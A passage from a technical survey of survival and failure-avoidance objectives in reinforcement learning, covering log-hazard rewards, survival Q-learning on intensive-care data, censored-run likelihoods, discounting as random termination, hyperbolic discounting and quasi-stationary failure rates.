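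The same method can handle some other goals. Abate and colleagues suggest adding a running cost to the state and treating an excessive cost as a failure. To limit wear on the heaters, for example, the state would include the number of switches so far, and the system would leave the safe set when that number exceeded a limit. The safe set can also shrink over time, which requires the system to settle near a target. Each quantity added to the state enlarges the table of states.

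### From products to sums

Standard reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, whereas survival is a product over steps. One way to express survival as a sum is to give a reward of 1 at step $N$ if the system is still safe, and no reward before then. The expected total reward then equals $S(N)$, provided the agent can observe how many steps remain.

Maximising the probability of surviving to a fixed horizon is a special case of maximising the probability of reaching a target set before a failure set. *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) studies the general problem for applications such as steering an aircraft to its destination without a collision. The controller collects rewards until the system enters either set. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the target, the expected total is the probability of reaching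 it before failing. For survival to a fixed horizon, the state can include the number of steps remaining, and the target is then "safe with no steps left". A reward of 1 for every step before the system enters either set gives the expected exit time instead, so the two survival objectives differ only in when the controller receives the reward.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a policy depending only on the current state is optimal under continuity conditions, provided that every policy eventually reaches one set or the other. This is consistent with the ledge example because the state here includes the time remaining. They also warn against adding a constant to every reward. The constant does not affect which policy is optimal in a task of fixed length, but when the length depends on the agent's behaviour, it can make a controller stay outside the target to collect more reward instead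 of heading for it.

A single reward for surviving to the horizon represents the objective correctly but is hard to learn from. If a policy survives 99.9% of runs, all of those runs return the same reward and carry no information about which actions were risky. An agent that knows its hazard at each step gets much more information, even from runs it survives. But the probability of surviving a run is the product of the survival probabilities at each step, so an algorithm that adds rewards cannot use the hazards directly.

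Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, takes logarithms to turn the product into a sum. Let $h(x,a)$ be the hazard after taking action $a$ in state $x$. His derivation treats the state as if it kept evolving after death, with a separate random draw at each step deciding whether the agent is still alive. A given path then has survival probability $\prod_k (1-h(x_k,a_k))$, and $S(N)$ is the average of this product over paths. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

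$$\log S(N) \ \ge\ E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \log\big(1-h(X_k,A_k)\big)\right].$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary expected total reward, with a reward of $\log(1-h)$ at each step, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. Yoshida reaches the bound by a longer route that also gives the size of the gap between its two sides. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of paths under the policy and the same distribution conditional on survival, which measures how much the two differ. It is zero when the agent is equally likely to survive every path. The method requires every hazard to be below 1, because a hazard of 1 gives a reward of minus infinity.

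Raising a lower bound doesn't always raise the quantity it bounds. Suppose that action 1 leads to a state from which the agent survives with probability 0.9. Action 2 leads, with equal chance, to a state where survival is certain or to one where the agent survives with probability 0.805. Action 2 is better, because its survival probability is $(1 + 0.805)/2 = 0.9025$. But the average logarithm of the survival probability is $\log 0.9 = -0.1054$ for action 1 and $\tfrac12 \log 0.805 = -0.1085$ for action 2, so an agent trained on the log reward prefers action 1.

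The mistake lowers the survival probability by only a quarter of a percentage point here, but the loss can be much larger. If action 2 led to survival probabilities of 1 or 0.01, the true average would be 0.505. An agent maximising the average logarithm would value the action the same as a sure survival probability of 0.1, and would prefer any action with a fixed probability above 0.1. The log reward in effect replaces the ordinary average over paths with the geometric average, which a few very dangerous paths pull down sharply. The two averages nearly agree when all paths are quite safe, differing by at most about 0.00001 if every path has a survival probability of at least 0.99.

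Yoshida tested the reward on a simulated agent in a three-by-three grid containing one food object and one poisonous object. The agent initially didn't know which was which. Its battery lost one point per step and gained five from food. The chance of surviving a step was 100% at a battery level of 60 and lower on either side, falling to about 90% at a level of 50, and eating poison halved it. After training, the agent kept its battery near 60 and ate food, and the median number of poisonous objects it ate was zero. Its median survival time grew well beyond that of an agent acting at random, which lasted no more than 25 steps. Yoshida didn't compare the log reward with any other, such as a bonus of one per step, so the result shows that the log reward can work but not that it works better.

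The experiment also departs from the derivation because its training episodes stopped at death, whereas the bound sums the log reward over a fixed number of steps. Every log reward is zero or negative, so an agent that dies early avoids further negative rewards. If death is eventually certain, the hazards an agent faces before it dies add up to one on average, because the hazard at each step is the chance of dying at that step. For small hazards, $\log(1-h)$ is close to $-h$, so almost every cautious policy would have an expected total of about $-1$. With a constant hazard of 1% the expected total is $-1.005$, and with 0.1% it is $-1.0005$, although the second agent lives ten times as long on average.

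Yoshida's agent avoided this problem because it discounted future rewards, multiplying them by 0.95 for each step of delay. When hazards are small, the expected total is then close to $-E[0.95^{T-1}]$, where $T$ is the time of death, and this favours dying later. The experiment's success therefore supports using a discounted reward that ends at death more than it supports the bound itself.

### Survival probabilities for intensive-care patients

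Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, keeps the multiplication and changes the learning rule instead. The method is a variant of Q-learning, which estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the probability that a patient survives a stay in intensive care. It is 1 once the patient leaves the unit alive and 0 at death, and otherwise

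$$Q(s,a) = \big(1-h(s,a)\big)\,E\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the patient's next state, given survival. In ordinary Q-learning a constant discount factor stands in place of $1-h(s,a)$, so the change to existing software is very small. In the example with two actions, this rule gives action 2 its correct value of 0.9025.

The horizon is the length of the patient's stay, which is random, so the rule does not depend on the time remaining. The convergence proof assumes that every patient still in the unit has a hazard above some positive number. If a patient could remain in one state forever at no risk, any value of $Q$ for that state would satisfy the equation.

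The data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and covered 18,472 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,828 died. The records contained about 2.6 million hourly transitions, and the actions were nine combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Because nobody knows the true hazard, Nanayakkara trained a neural network to predict death within the next hour.

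For comparison, a standard method received a reward of $+1$ when a patient left the unit alive and $-1$ at death. In the last 24 hours before a death, its median value was still above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survival values separated patients who died from those who lived much more clearly. As death approached, the standard method recommended vasopressors more often, while the survival method recommended them less often. The doctors had also used them less often, and Nanayakkara had no explanation for this similarity. Over all states, however, the survival method recommended neither fluids nor vasopressors 60% of the time, compared with 28% for the doctors.

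None of this shows that the recommendations would save lives, and Nanayakkara does not claim they would. The records contain only the outcomes of the treatments doctors chose, and methods for judging a different policy from such records are unreliable in intensive care. Doctors also tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients. If the recorded state omits some of the signs they responded to, the hazard model will count deaths caused by the illness as effects of the treatment, which may be one reason it recommends so little treatment. The study also left out patients who died in hospital after leaving intensive care, so the model's data included no examples of patients released too early.

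The values are also hard to interpret as literal probabilities. Only 0.07% of the recorded states were deaths, so the network was trained on a sample in which deaths were much more common. This raises the predicted hazard unless a later step corrects for it, and Nanayakkara describes no correction. The error compounds over the average record of about 140 hours. Overstating the hazard by one percentage point an hour would reduce the estimated survival probability of a patient who was certain to survive from 100% to 24%. Comparisons between patients can still be informative, since a uniform overstatement affects all of them.

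### Learning survival curves from unfinished runs

The intensive-care records all end in release or death, but tests of a machine often stop before it fails. Statisticians call such a test *right-censored*, because the time to failure is known only to be longer than the test.

Suppose ten robots each walk for up to 100 steps. Four fall, after 50 steps on average, and six are still upright at the end. If the hazard is constant, the correct estimate is four falls in 800 steps, or 0.5% per step, because the six robots that stayed upright contribute 600 steps and no falls. Leaving out those six runs raises the estimate to 2% (four falls in 200 steps), and counting the end of each as a fall raises it to 1.25% (ten falls in 800 steps).

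The general method chooses the hazards that make the observed runs most likely. Let $h_j$ be the hazard after $j$ steps. A run that fails at step $t$ survived $t-1$ steps and then failed, and a run that stops unfailed after $c$ steps survived all of them. Their contributions to the log-likelihood are

$$\log h_{t-1} + \sum_{j=0}^{t-2}\log(1-h_j) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{c-1}\log(1-h_j).$$

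This is valid if the reason for stopping is unrelated to the risk of failure. If engineers halt tests because the robot has begun to wobble, the data leave out failures that were about to happen, and the estimated hazard is too low.

In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) train neural networks on this likelihood, with a hazard that depends on the state, the action and the number of steps ahead. The event is reaching a goal, so "survival" means not having reached it yet, and the agent tries to make the survival curve fall quickly. *ChronoSRL* (2026) uses the same likelihood over a fixed window of steps, where an unfinished example contributes the log-probability of not reaching the goal within the window. If the event were failure, that probability would be the chance of surviving to a fixed horizon, and the agent would try to raise it, but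 neither work tests this use.

Experiments by Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues show how strongly the definition of the event affects behaviour. When the event was touching the goal once, a simulated humanoid controlled by their deepest network reached the goal every time, but it lunged at full speed and fell on arrival. When the event was staying at the goal for 32 consecutive steps, the humanoid slowed down and spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps there.

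A learned curve also depends on the policy that produced the data. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues follow common practice in reusing runs from earlier versions of the agent, although the hazards strictly describe those versions. If the event were failure, a curve learned from a poor early policy would overstate the risk for a better one. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) treats failure as an event, in tasks where the end of a run is the only sign of failure, but it learns which states the agent will visit rather than a distribution of failure times. It finds that normalising the distribution of future states leads to overestimated values when failure ends runs early.

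### Choosing the horizon

A system that runs indefinitely has no natural $N$. A common approach is to plan a fixed number of steps ahead, take the best first action, and then plan the same number of steps ahead from the new state. On the crumbling ledge, a robot that plans five steps ahead chooses to stay. It faces the same choice at every step, so it never jumps, and it falls after 50 steps on average. A robot that plans six steps ahead jumps at once and lasts 901 steps on average.

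A longer horizon avoids this trap but makes all the survival probabilities smaller. The robot that jumps at once has a 33% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.004% chance of surviving 10,000. If it stays on the ledge, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about two in a billion. Jumping is better at every horizon of six steps or more, but both probabilities tend to zero as the horizon grows.

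Wherever the earlier result on repeated risk applies, $p_n(x)$ tends to zero from every state as $n$ grows. Every state then has value zero in the infinite-horizon recursion, so every action is optimal. Abate and colleagues mention extending their method to infinite time to keep a system near an operating point indefinitely. In their heating example, the maximum probability of doing this is zero, because Gaussian noise can push a room out of range from any temperature. Policies whose survival probabilities all tend to zero can still be ranked by how fast those probabilities fall.

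## Discounting as a constant chance of termination

A designer can let each run end at random, with the same probability at every step, instead of fixing the horizon. The standard reinforcement learning objective does this implicitly by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The expected discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total when the process has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at each step.

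### The equivalence

Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, and let $N$ be a random end time that is independent of everything the system and the agent do. The agent collects the rewards from step 0 to step $N-1$. After each of these steps the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$, so it must continue $t$ times in a row to reach step $t$, and $P(N>t) = \gamma^t$. An end time of this kind is a *geometric horizon*, and its mean is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The expected total reward up to $N$ is

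$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} E\big[r_t\,\mathbf{1}\{N>t\}\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} P(N>t)\,E[r_t] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t E[r_t],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{N>t\}$ is 1 if the process reaches step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The second equality uses the independence of $N$. If the rewards are bounded, exchanging the sum and the average is legitimate. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, credit the identity to Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes.

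A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance of termination per step and a mean horizon of 100 steps. In continuous time, a process that ends at a constant rate $\lambda$ is still running at time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. This probability equals $\gamma^t$ when $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to a rate of 0.01005 per step.

The mean horizon in seconds depends on the length of a step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the mean horizon is 100 steps, which is one second for a robot that chooses 100 actions per second and ten seconds for one that chooses ten. If the designer makes the steps ten times shorter, $\gamma$ has to rise to $0.99^{1/10} \approx 0.999$ to keep the horizon the same in seconds.

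The two totals agree only on average. If every step gives a reward of one and failure is impossible, the discounted total at $\gamma = 0.99$ is always 100. The undiscounted total up to a geometric end time also averages 100, but its standard deviation is 99.5. An objective that penalises variability would therefore have different values in the two problems.

### Shapley's stochastic games

Random termination came into the theory of sequential decisions with Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*. Two players move simultaneously, one pays the other an amount that depends on the state and the moves, and the game then either stops or passes to a new state at random. Lecture notes by Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, set out the argument. The game has a positive chance of stopping whatever the state and the moves. If $s$ is the smallest such chance and $M$ the largest payment,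 the expected total cannot exceed

$$M + (1-s)M + (1-s)^2M + \dots = \frac{M}{s}.$$

This is the same geometric sum that capped the expected time to failure at $n/e$. The chance of stopping may differ between states and moves, and discounting is the special case in which it is always $1-\gamma$. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, describe the 1953 result as a proof that such games have a discounted value. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* drops the assumption that play eventually stops and gives an algorithm for games that go on forever.

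The chance of stopping also makes the problem easier to compute. One round of value iteration multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most $1-s$, or $\gamma$ in the discounted case. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, value iteration starting from zero is within one unit of the correct values after 459 rounds, however long the system lasts. But no discounted total can exceed 100 here, so the values give little indication of whether the system lasts a million steps or a billion.

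### Survival over a geometric horizon

Now let the reward be one for every safe step and zero after failure. The average reward at step $t$ is $S(t)$, so the discounted total is $V_\gamma = \sum_t \gamma^t S(t)$. The last step before the end is step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. Multiplying the total by $1-\gamma$ therefore averages the survival curve over that random last step:

$$(1-\gamma)V_\gamma = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} P(N = t+1)\,S(t) = P(T \ge N).$$

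The discounted total is the probability that no failure occurs before the geometrically distributed end time $N$, divided by $1-\gamma$. It also equals $E[\min(T,N)]$, the expected value of the failure time $T$ capped at $N$ instead of at a fixed time. With a constant hazard of 1% and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total is 50.3 and the probability of surviving until $N$ is 0.503.

A fixed horizon made the best action on the crumbling ledge depend on the number of steps left. A geometric horizon avoids this because it is *memoryless*. If the process has not ended by step $t$, the chance that it continues for another $k$ steps is still $\gamma^k$. The agent therefore faces the same problem whenever it returns to the same state, so a single rule that depends only on the state is enough. In continuous time, the exponential is the only memoryless survival function (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022,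 *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*).

To see what happens as $\gamma$ approaches 1, add up the rewards within a single run. A run that fails at step $T$ collects $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} = (1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$V_\gamma = \frac{1 - E[\gamma^T]}{1-\gamma},$$

with $\gamma^T$ counted as zero if the run never fails. As $\gamma$ tends to 1, each run's total rises towards $T$, and $V_\gamma$ tends to the expected time to failure where that is finite. The product $(1-\gamma)V_\gamma$ tends to the probability of never failing, because $\gamma^T$ tends to 1 in every run that fails.

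The second limit is a case of a general result, reviewed by Dewanto and Gallagher, that in a finite system $1-\gamma$ times the discounted total tends to the long-run average reward per step as $\gamma \to 1$. This average is one for a run that never fails and zero for any other run. If failure is certain under every policy, the average is always zero and cannot rank the policies. Dewanto and Gallagher observe the same of any task that always ends in a state with no further reward.

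Discounting can separate policies that the expected time to failure cannot. In the earlier example of Brownian motion that starts at 1 and fails at 0, upward drifts of 0, 1 and 2 all gave an infinite expected time. For a drift $\mu$ and a termination rate $\lambda$, the expected discounted survival time is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\mu-\sqrt{\mu^2+2\lambda}}\right).$$

At $\lambda = 0.01$, this is 13.2 with no drift, 86.6 with a drift of 1 and 98.2 with a drift of 2, out of a maximum of 100.

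With finitely many states and actions, there is always a policy that remains optimal for every discount factor above some critical value. Such a policy is *Blackwell optimal*. For survival rewards, splitting the total into runs that never fail and runs that do gives

$$V_\gamma = \frac{P(T=\infty)}{1-\gamma} + E\left[\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\,;\,T<\infty\right].$$

Near $\gamma = 1$ the first term dominates, so a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible probability of never failing. Among policies that tie on this, it maximises the second term, which tends to the average of $T$ with runs that never fail counted as zero. If failure is certain under every policy, that average is the expected time to failure. A single sufficiently high discount factor is therefore enough to apply both criteria, but Dewanto and Gallagher note that the critical value is hard to determine.

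### The assumed hazard and the real one

Some discount factors describe a real feature of the environment. Dewanto and Gallagher give the examples of someone shutting down a robot, an engine failing because of the weather, and inflation reducing the value of money. But often nobody has measured such a risk, and the designer chooses $\gamma$ to keep totals finite or to make learning more stable. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a discount factor *artificial*, because it belongs to the solution method and not to the environment.

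An artificial discount factor adds an assumed hazard to the real one. If the real chance of failure is $h$ per step, the agent plans as if it continued with probability $\gamma(1-h)$, and its discounted total is

$$V_\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}.$$

A real hazard of 0.1% per step gives an expected time to failure of 1,000 steps. Halving the hazard doubles that time, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it raises the discounted total by less than 5%, from 91 to 95.3. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the same change raises the total from 909 to 1,667. When the assumed hazard is much larger than the real one, the assumed termination usually comes before the real failure, so reducing the real hazard barely affects the objective.

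The two hazards can also count the same risk twice. Suppose a robot falls in 1% of steps and its designer sets $\gamma = 0.99$ to represent this risk. If the simulator already includes the falls, the agent plans as if it continued with probability 0.9801 at each step, so its mean horizon is about 50 steps instead of 100.

Discounting has its largest effect on failures that lie far ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure 500 steps away has a weight of $0.99^{500} = 0.0066$. An agent that is certain to fail at step 500 collects 99.34, compared with 100 for an agent that never fails. The difference is less than the reward for one safe step, so a small bonus for speed could outweigh it. Even without a bonus, the agent can neglect late failures. A policy that has a 1% chance of failing at step 1 and is otherwise safe forever collects 99.01 on average, so the agent prefers certain failure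 at step 500. A discount factor above about 0.991 would reverse this preference.

Raising $\gamma$ reduces this neglect but makes learning harder. Dewanto and Gallagher report that Q-learning converges more slowly at higher discount factors, while lower ones produce policies that are worse in the long run. The variance of the estimates that many algorithms use to improve a policy also grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$.

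### What the equivalence requires

A single discount factor describes termination correctly only if the chance of termination is constant, known and independent of the agent's state and actions. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that the geometric model may be inaccurate when termination depends on states or actions. For example, operators might switch off a robot in 2% of the steps in which it moves fast and in none of those in which it moves slowly. Setting $\gamma = 0.99$ assumes a 1% chance in every step, which understates the risk of moving fast and overstates the risk of moving slowly. The model then needs a continuation probability for each state and action.

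Survival problems always include failures that the agent can influence, since otherwise it could not improve its chance of survival. Those failures belong in the transition probabilities, because the discount factor can represent only risks that the agent cannot influence.

The assumption that the chance of termination is constant is easier to relax, because the proof relies on independence and uses the geometric distribution only in the last step. For any independent end time $N$, a reward at step $t$ has weight $P(N>t)$. For instance, if a warehouse closes at a known hour, every reward before closing has weight 1 and every reward after it has weight 0, as in a fixed-horizon problem. When the chance of termination is not constant, the best policy may depend on the time as well as the state.

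### Uncertain hazards and hyperbolic discounting

A hazard may also be constant but unknown. Each run has its own termination rate $\lambda$, fixed throughout the run, and the agent knows only the distribution of possible rates. Peter Sozou (1998) derived a discount function from this uncertainty. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, and Schultheis and colleagues both build on his work.

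A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, whose name has nothing to do with the discount factor. It has two positive parameters $a$ and $b$, a mean of $a/b$ and a density proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$. Averaging the exponential survival curve over this distribution gives

$$S(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{b^a\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}}{\Gamma(a)}\,d\lambda = \left(\frac{b}{b+t}\right)^a.$$

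Multiplying by $e^{-\lambda t}$ only changes $b$ to $b+t$ in the exponent, so the integral is a ratio of two normalising constants. With $a = 1$ and $k = 1/b$, the curve is $1/(1+kt)$, the standard form of *hyperbolic discounting*. Fedus and colleagues cite evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount this way.

The hyperbola falls much more slowly than an exponential with the same mean hazard rate. For $a = 1$ and $b = 100$, the mean rate is 0.01 per step, and a reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.167. With a known rate of 0.01, its weight would be 0.0067. The weights differ because the true rate may be far below 0.01, and nearly all runs that last 500 steps have low rates.

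Survival is therefore evidence of a low hazard. If the process lasts until time $t$, the agent's belief becomes, by Bayes' rule, a gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b+t$, and the expected hazard falls from $a/b$ to $a/(b+t)$. In the example, the expected hazard halves after 100 steps, although the actual hazard in any given run is constant. Similarly, if each machine in a fleet has a constant hazard but some are more fragile than others, the failure rate among the survivors declines as the fragile ones fail. An engineer could mistake this for machines improving with age.

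Uncertainty about the hazard also raises the expected end time, which is $b/(a-1)$ when $a$ is above 1 and infinite otherwise. At a mean rate of 0.01, the expected end time is 100 steps for a known hazard, 200 for a belief with $a=2$ and $b=200$, and infinite for a belief with $a=1$ and $b=100$.

Hyperbolic discounting may therefore fail to keep total reward finite, which is one of the main reasons for discounting. Schultheis and colleagues prove that the total stays below infinity if $a > 1$ and the reward has an upper bound. They also state that it is infinite if $a \le 1$ and the reward has a lower bound, but their proof of this works only when the lower bound is positive, because a reward of zero everywhere gives a total of zero. This matters for survival objectives, where the reward drops to zero at failure. If the expected time to failure is finite, the hyperbolic total is finite for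 every $a$, since it cannot exceed the undiscounted total. If a policy might never fail and $a \le 1$, the total is infinite, and the criterion again cannot rank such policies.

### Preference reversals

Fedus and colleagues illustrate the behavioural consequence with the example of a stranger who offers \$1 million now or \$1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money now. If the stranger instead offers \$1 million in 365 days or \$1.1 million in 366 days, many would wait the extra day.

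Hyperbolic discounting can produce both choices, but exponential discounting cannot, because one day's delay always multiplies the value by the same factor. With hyperbolic discounting at $k = 0.2$ per day, \$1.1 million tomorrow is worth \$917,000 today, less than the immediate million. If both payments are delayed by a year, the smaller is worth about \$13,500 today and the larger about \$14,800, so the preference reverses.

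The person's choice on day 365 depends on whether they learn from having got that far. Someone who now measures $t$ from that day, still weighting rewards by $1/(1+kt)$, faces the original choice again and takes the million instead of waiting as planned. According to Fedus and colleagues, Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only exponential discounting avoids this inconsistency when delays are always measured from the present.

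Someone who treats the discount function as a belief about a hazard has instead seen the offer survive for a year. The parameter $b$ has risen from 5 to 370 days, the expected hazard has fallen from 20% to 0.27% per day, and \$1.1 million tomorrow is now worth \$1.097 million, so this person waits as planned. Their preference between "now" and "tomorrow" has still reversed since day 0, but because the offer's survival gave them new information.

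### Agents that discount hyperbolically

Standard algorithms rely on a Bellman equation with a constant $\gamma$, which hyperbolic weights do not satisfy. Fedus and colleagues get around this by writing the hyperbolic weight as a mixture of exponential ones:

$$\frac{1}{1+kt} = \int_0^1 w(\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,d\gamma, \qquad w(\gamma) = \frac{1}{k}\,\gamma^{1/k-1}.$$

For a fixed policy, the hyperbolic value of an action is the same mixture of its exponentially discounted values. A single neural network estimates these values for a finite set of discount factors, and their weighted sum approximates the hyperbolic value.

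This is exact only if all the values belong to the same policy. Schultheis and colleagues describe the method as solving a separate problem for each discount factor and combining the results. The best policy can differ between discount factors, and the mixture is then not the value of any policy a single agent could follow. They also point out that the resulting policy does not change with time. In effect, the agent acts at every step as if it had just started, without taking into account that it has survived so far.

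Neither problem arises in the first test, a simulated task called Pathworld in which the agent makes only one decision. It chooses among several paths, where path $i$ takes $i^2$ steps and ends with a reward of $i$. Fedus and colleagues trained the agent with hyperbolic discounting and no hazard. They then evaluated it without discounting, drawing a new hazard for each run from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The true value of path $i$ is therefore $i/(1+0.05i^2)$.

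The mean squared error of the hyperbolic estimates was 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents using a single discount factor. One of these agents, with $\gamma = 0.975$, still chose the best path, but its errors affect longer paths more. A path of 100 steps with a reward of 10 is worth 1.67 under hyperbolic discounting, but only $10 \times 0.975^{100} \approx 0.80$ with $\gamma = 0.975$. The agent could therefore choose wrongly if only long paths were available.

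The advantage shrinks when the assumed distribution of hazards is wrong. Doubling $k$ raised the error to 0.493, and halving it raised the error to 0.814, which is higher than the error with the best single discount factor. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the error was 0.235 with hyperbolic discounting, 0.266 with $\gamma = 0.975$, and 4.03 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Fedus and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting is more robust, but in this last case a well-chosen discount factor does almost as well.

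They also tested the method on Atari 2600 games by adding it to Rainbow, a strong learning algorithm. The modified agent improved on Rainbow in 14 of 19 randomly selected games, with three training runs per game. The improvement seems to come from training the network to predict rewards over many horizons, which gives it more to learn from, and probably not from hyperbolic discounting. A second agent that learned values for the same range of discount factors, but used only one of them to choose its actions, performed nearly as well. Hyperbolic discounting would not be expected to help in these games, because they have no hidden hazard that varies from run to run.

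Schultheis and colleagues let the policy depend on time. For an expected hazard $\alpha(t)$ that changes as the agent survives, the continuous-time Bellman equation is

$$\alpha(t)\,V(x,t) = \max_u\left\{r(x,u,t) + \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \mathcal{L}^u V\right\},$$

where $u$ is the action and $\mathcal{L}^u$ is the generator from the section on expected time to failure. With a reward of one, a constant hazard $\lambda$ and no dependence on time, this becomes $\max_u \mathcal{L}^u V + 1 = \lambda V$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives back the equation for the expected time to failure.

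To solve the equation, they train a neural network to predict $V$ from the state and time. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation at randomly chosen states and times. Because the equation can have several solutions, they start with a high hazard and lower it gradually to guide the network to the right one. The method requires a known model of the system and a finite set of actions.

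In one of the two tasks that Schultheis and colleagues simulate, a point moves along a line with a small reward nearby on the right and a larger one far to the left. The belief about the hazard has $a = 5$ and $b = 1$. The point first moves right and stays at the small reward, then crosses to the large one. Under exponential discounting with the same initial hazard, the policy never changes. The other task shows a similar switch, from spending income to investing it. These results show that the method produces the expected behaviour, but they do not compare the total rewards of the two kinds of discounting.

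The switch in the line task also matters in very few runs. Crossing from the small reward to the peak of the large one takes 1.5 units of time, and at the start the chance of surviving that long is only 1%. The crossing becomes worthwhile after about 1.7 units of time, according to a rough calculation that ignores the cost of moving and the rewards on the way. Fewer than 1% of runs are still going by then. An agent that discounts exponentially would therefore lose little average reward by never switching, although it would choose badly in the rare runs that last.

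## The long-run failure rate, and why the criteria can choose different policies

A fixed horizon and a discount factor both require the designer to choose a timescale. The long-run failure rate does not. It is the exponential rate at which the survival probability falls over very long times:

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\log S(t).$$

A policy with a constant hazard of 1% per step has $S(t) = 0.99^t$, so its rate is $-\log 0.99 = 0.01005$ per step. The best policy by this criterion has the lowest rate.

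### The eigenvalue that sets the rate

Under a fixed policy, a system with finitely many states has a transition matrix with one row and one column per state. Deleting the row and column of the failure state leaves a matrix $Q$ of probabilities of moving between safe states. A row of $Q$ adds up to less than 1 if the system can fail from that state in one step. Entry $(i,j)$ of $Q^t$ is the probability that the system, starting in state $i$, is in state $j$ at time $t$ without having failed, so $S(t)$ from state $i$ is the sum of row $i$ of $Q^t$. The largest eigenvalue $L$ of $Q$ determines how fast these sums shrink over long times, and the long-run failure rate is $-\log L$.

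Suppose that the system can get from any safe state to any other without failing, and that failure is possible from at least one of them. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a classical result on matrices without negative entries, $L$ is then a real number between 0 and 1, and exactly one probability distribution $\mu$ over the safe states satisfies $\mu Q = L\mu$. This $\mu$ is the *quasi-stationary distribution*. If the starting state is random with distribution $\mu$, the system survives the first step with probability $L$, and the state of the survivors again has distribution $\mu$. Every later step repeats the first, so

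$$S(t) = L^t, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-L}.$$

An eigenvalue of 0.999 therefore means an expected time to failure of 1,000 steps. Some states may be much more dangerous than others, but the hazard is constant because the mix of states among the survivors no longer changes.

A system that starts in one particular state $i$ approaches the same behaviour. *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) states the theorem, which in the absence of periodic cycling gives

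$$S_i(t) \approx \pi_i L^t \quad \text{for large } t,$$

where the numbers $\pi_i$ satisfy $Q\pi = L\pi$ and average to 1 under $\mu$. The starting state changes the factor $\pi_i$ but has no effect on the rate.

In the coin example from Saglam and Byl, failure means two heads in a row, and the two safe states are those in which the last flip was a tail or a head. The largest eigenvalue is 0.999901, which gives an expected time to failure of 10,099 flips from the quasi-stationary distribution. The exact values are 10,100 flips after a tail and 10,000 after a head. The factors $\pi_i$ are 1.0001 after a tail and 0.990 after a head, so starting after a head lowers the chance of surviving any long period by about 1%, which is the chance that the next flip is also a head.

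The idea came from biology. *Representation and Characterization of Quasistationary Distributions for Markov Chains* (2024) traces it to Wright's 1931 work on gene frequencies in finite populations and credits Bartlett with the name. According to *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (2025), Bartlett argued that a population certain to die out may last long enough for its behaviour before then to matter. Darroch and Seneta later used the Perron–Frobenius theorem to prove that a finite system has only one such distribution.

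*Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) proves that if the system starts from $\mu$, the last safe state it visits and the failure state it enters are independent of the time of failure. This property could serve as a check on test data. If the last safe states before a machine's early failures differ from those before its late ones, the machine did not start from its quasi-stationary distribution.

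The assumption that the system can move between all safe states does not hold for a robot that jumps from the crumbling ledge to firmer ground, because it never returns to the ledge. The largest eigenvalue among the regions the robot can reach then determines the long-run failure rate. Here that eigenvalue is 0.999, for the firmer ground. The 10% of jumps that fail do not affect this rate.

### Finding the policy with the lowest rate

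To compare policies, let $L^*$ be a number and $\Psi$ a function, positive in every safe state, that satisfy

$$L^*\,\Psi(x) = \max_a E[\Psi(X_1) \mid X_0 = x,\ a] \quad \text{for } x \notin F, \qquad \Psi(x) = 0 \quad \text{for } x \in F.$$

The equation for the expected time to failure adds one at each step, whereas this equation multiplies by $L^*$. Applying it $t$ times shows that every policy satisfies

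$$E[\Psi(X_t)\,;\,T>t] \le (L^*)^t\,\Psi(x),$$

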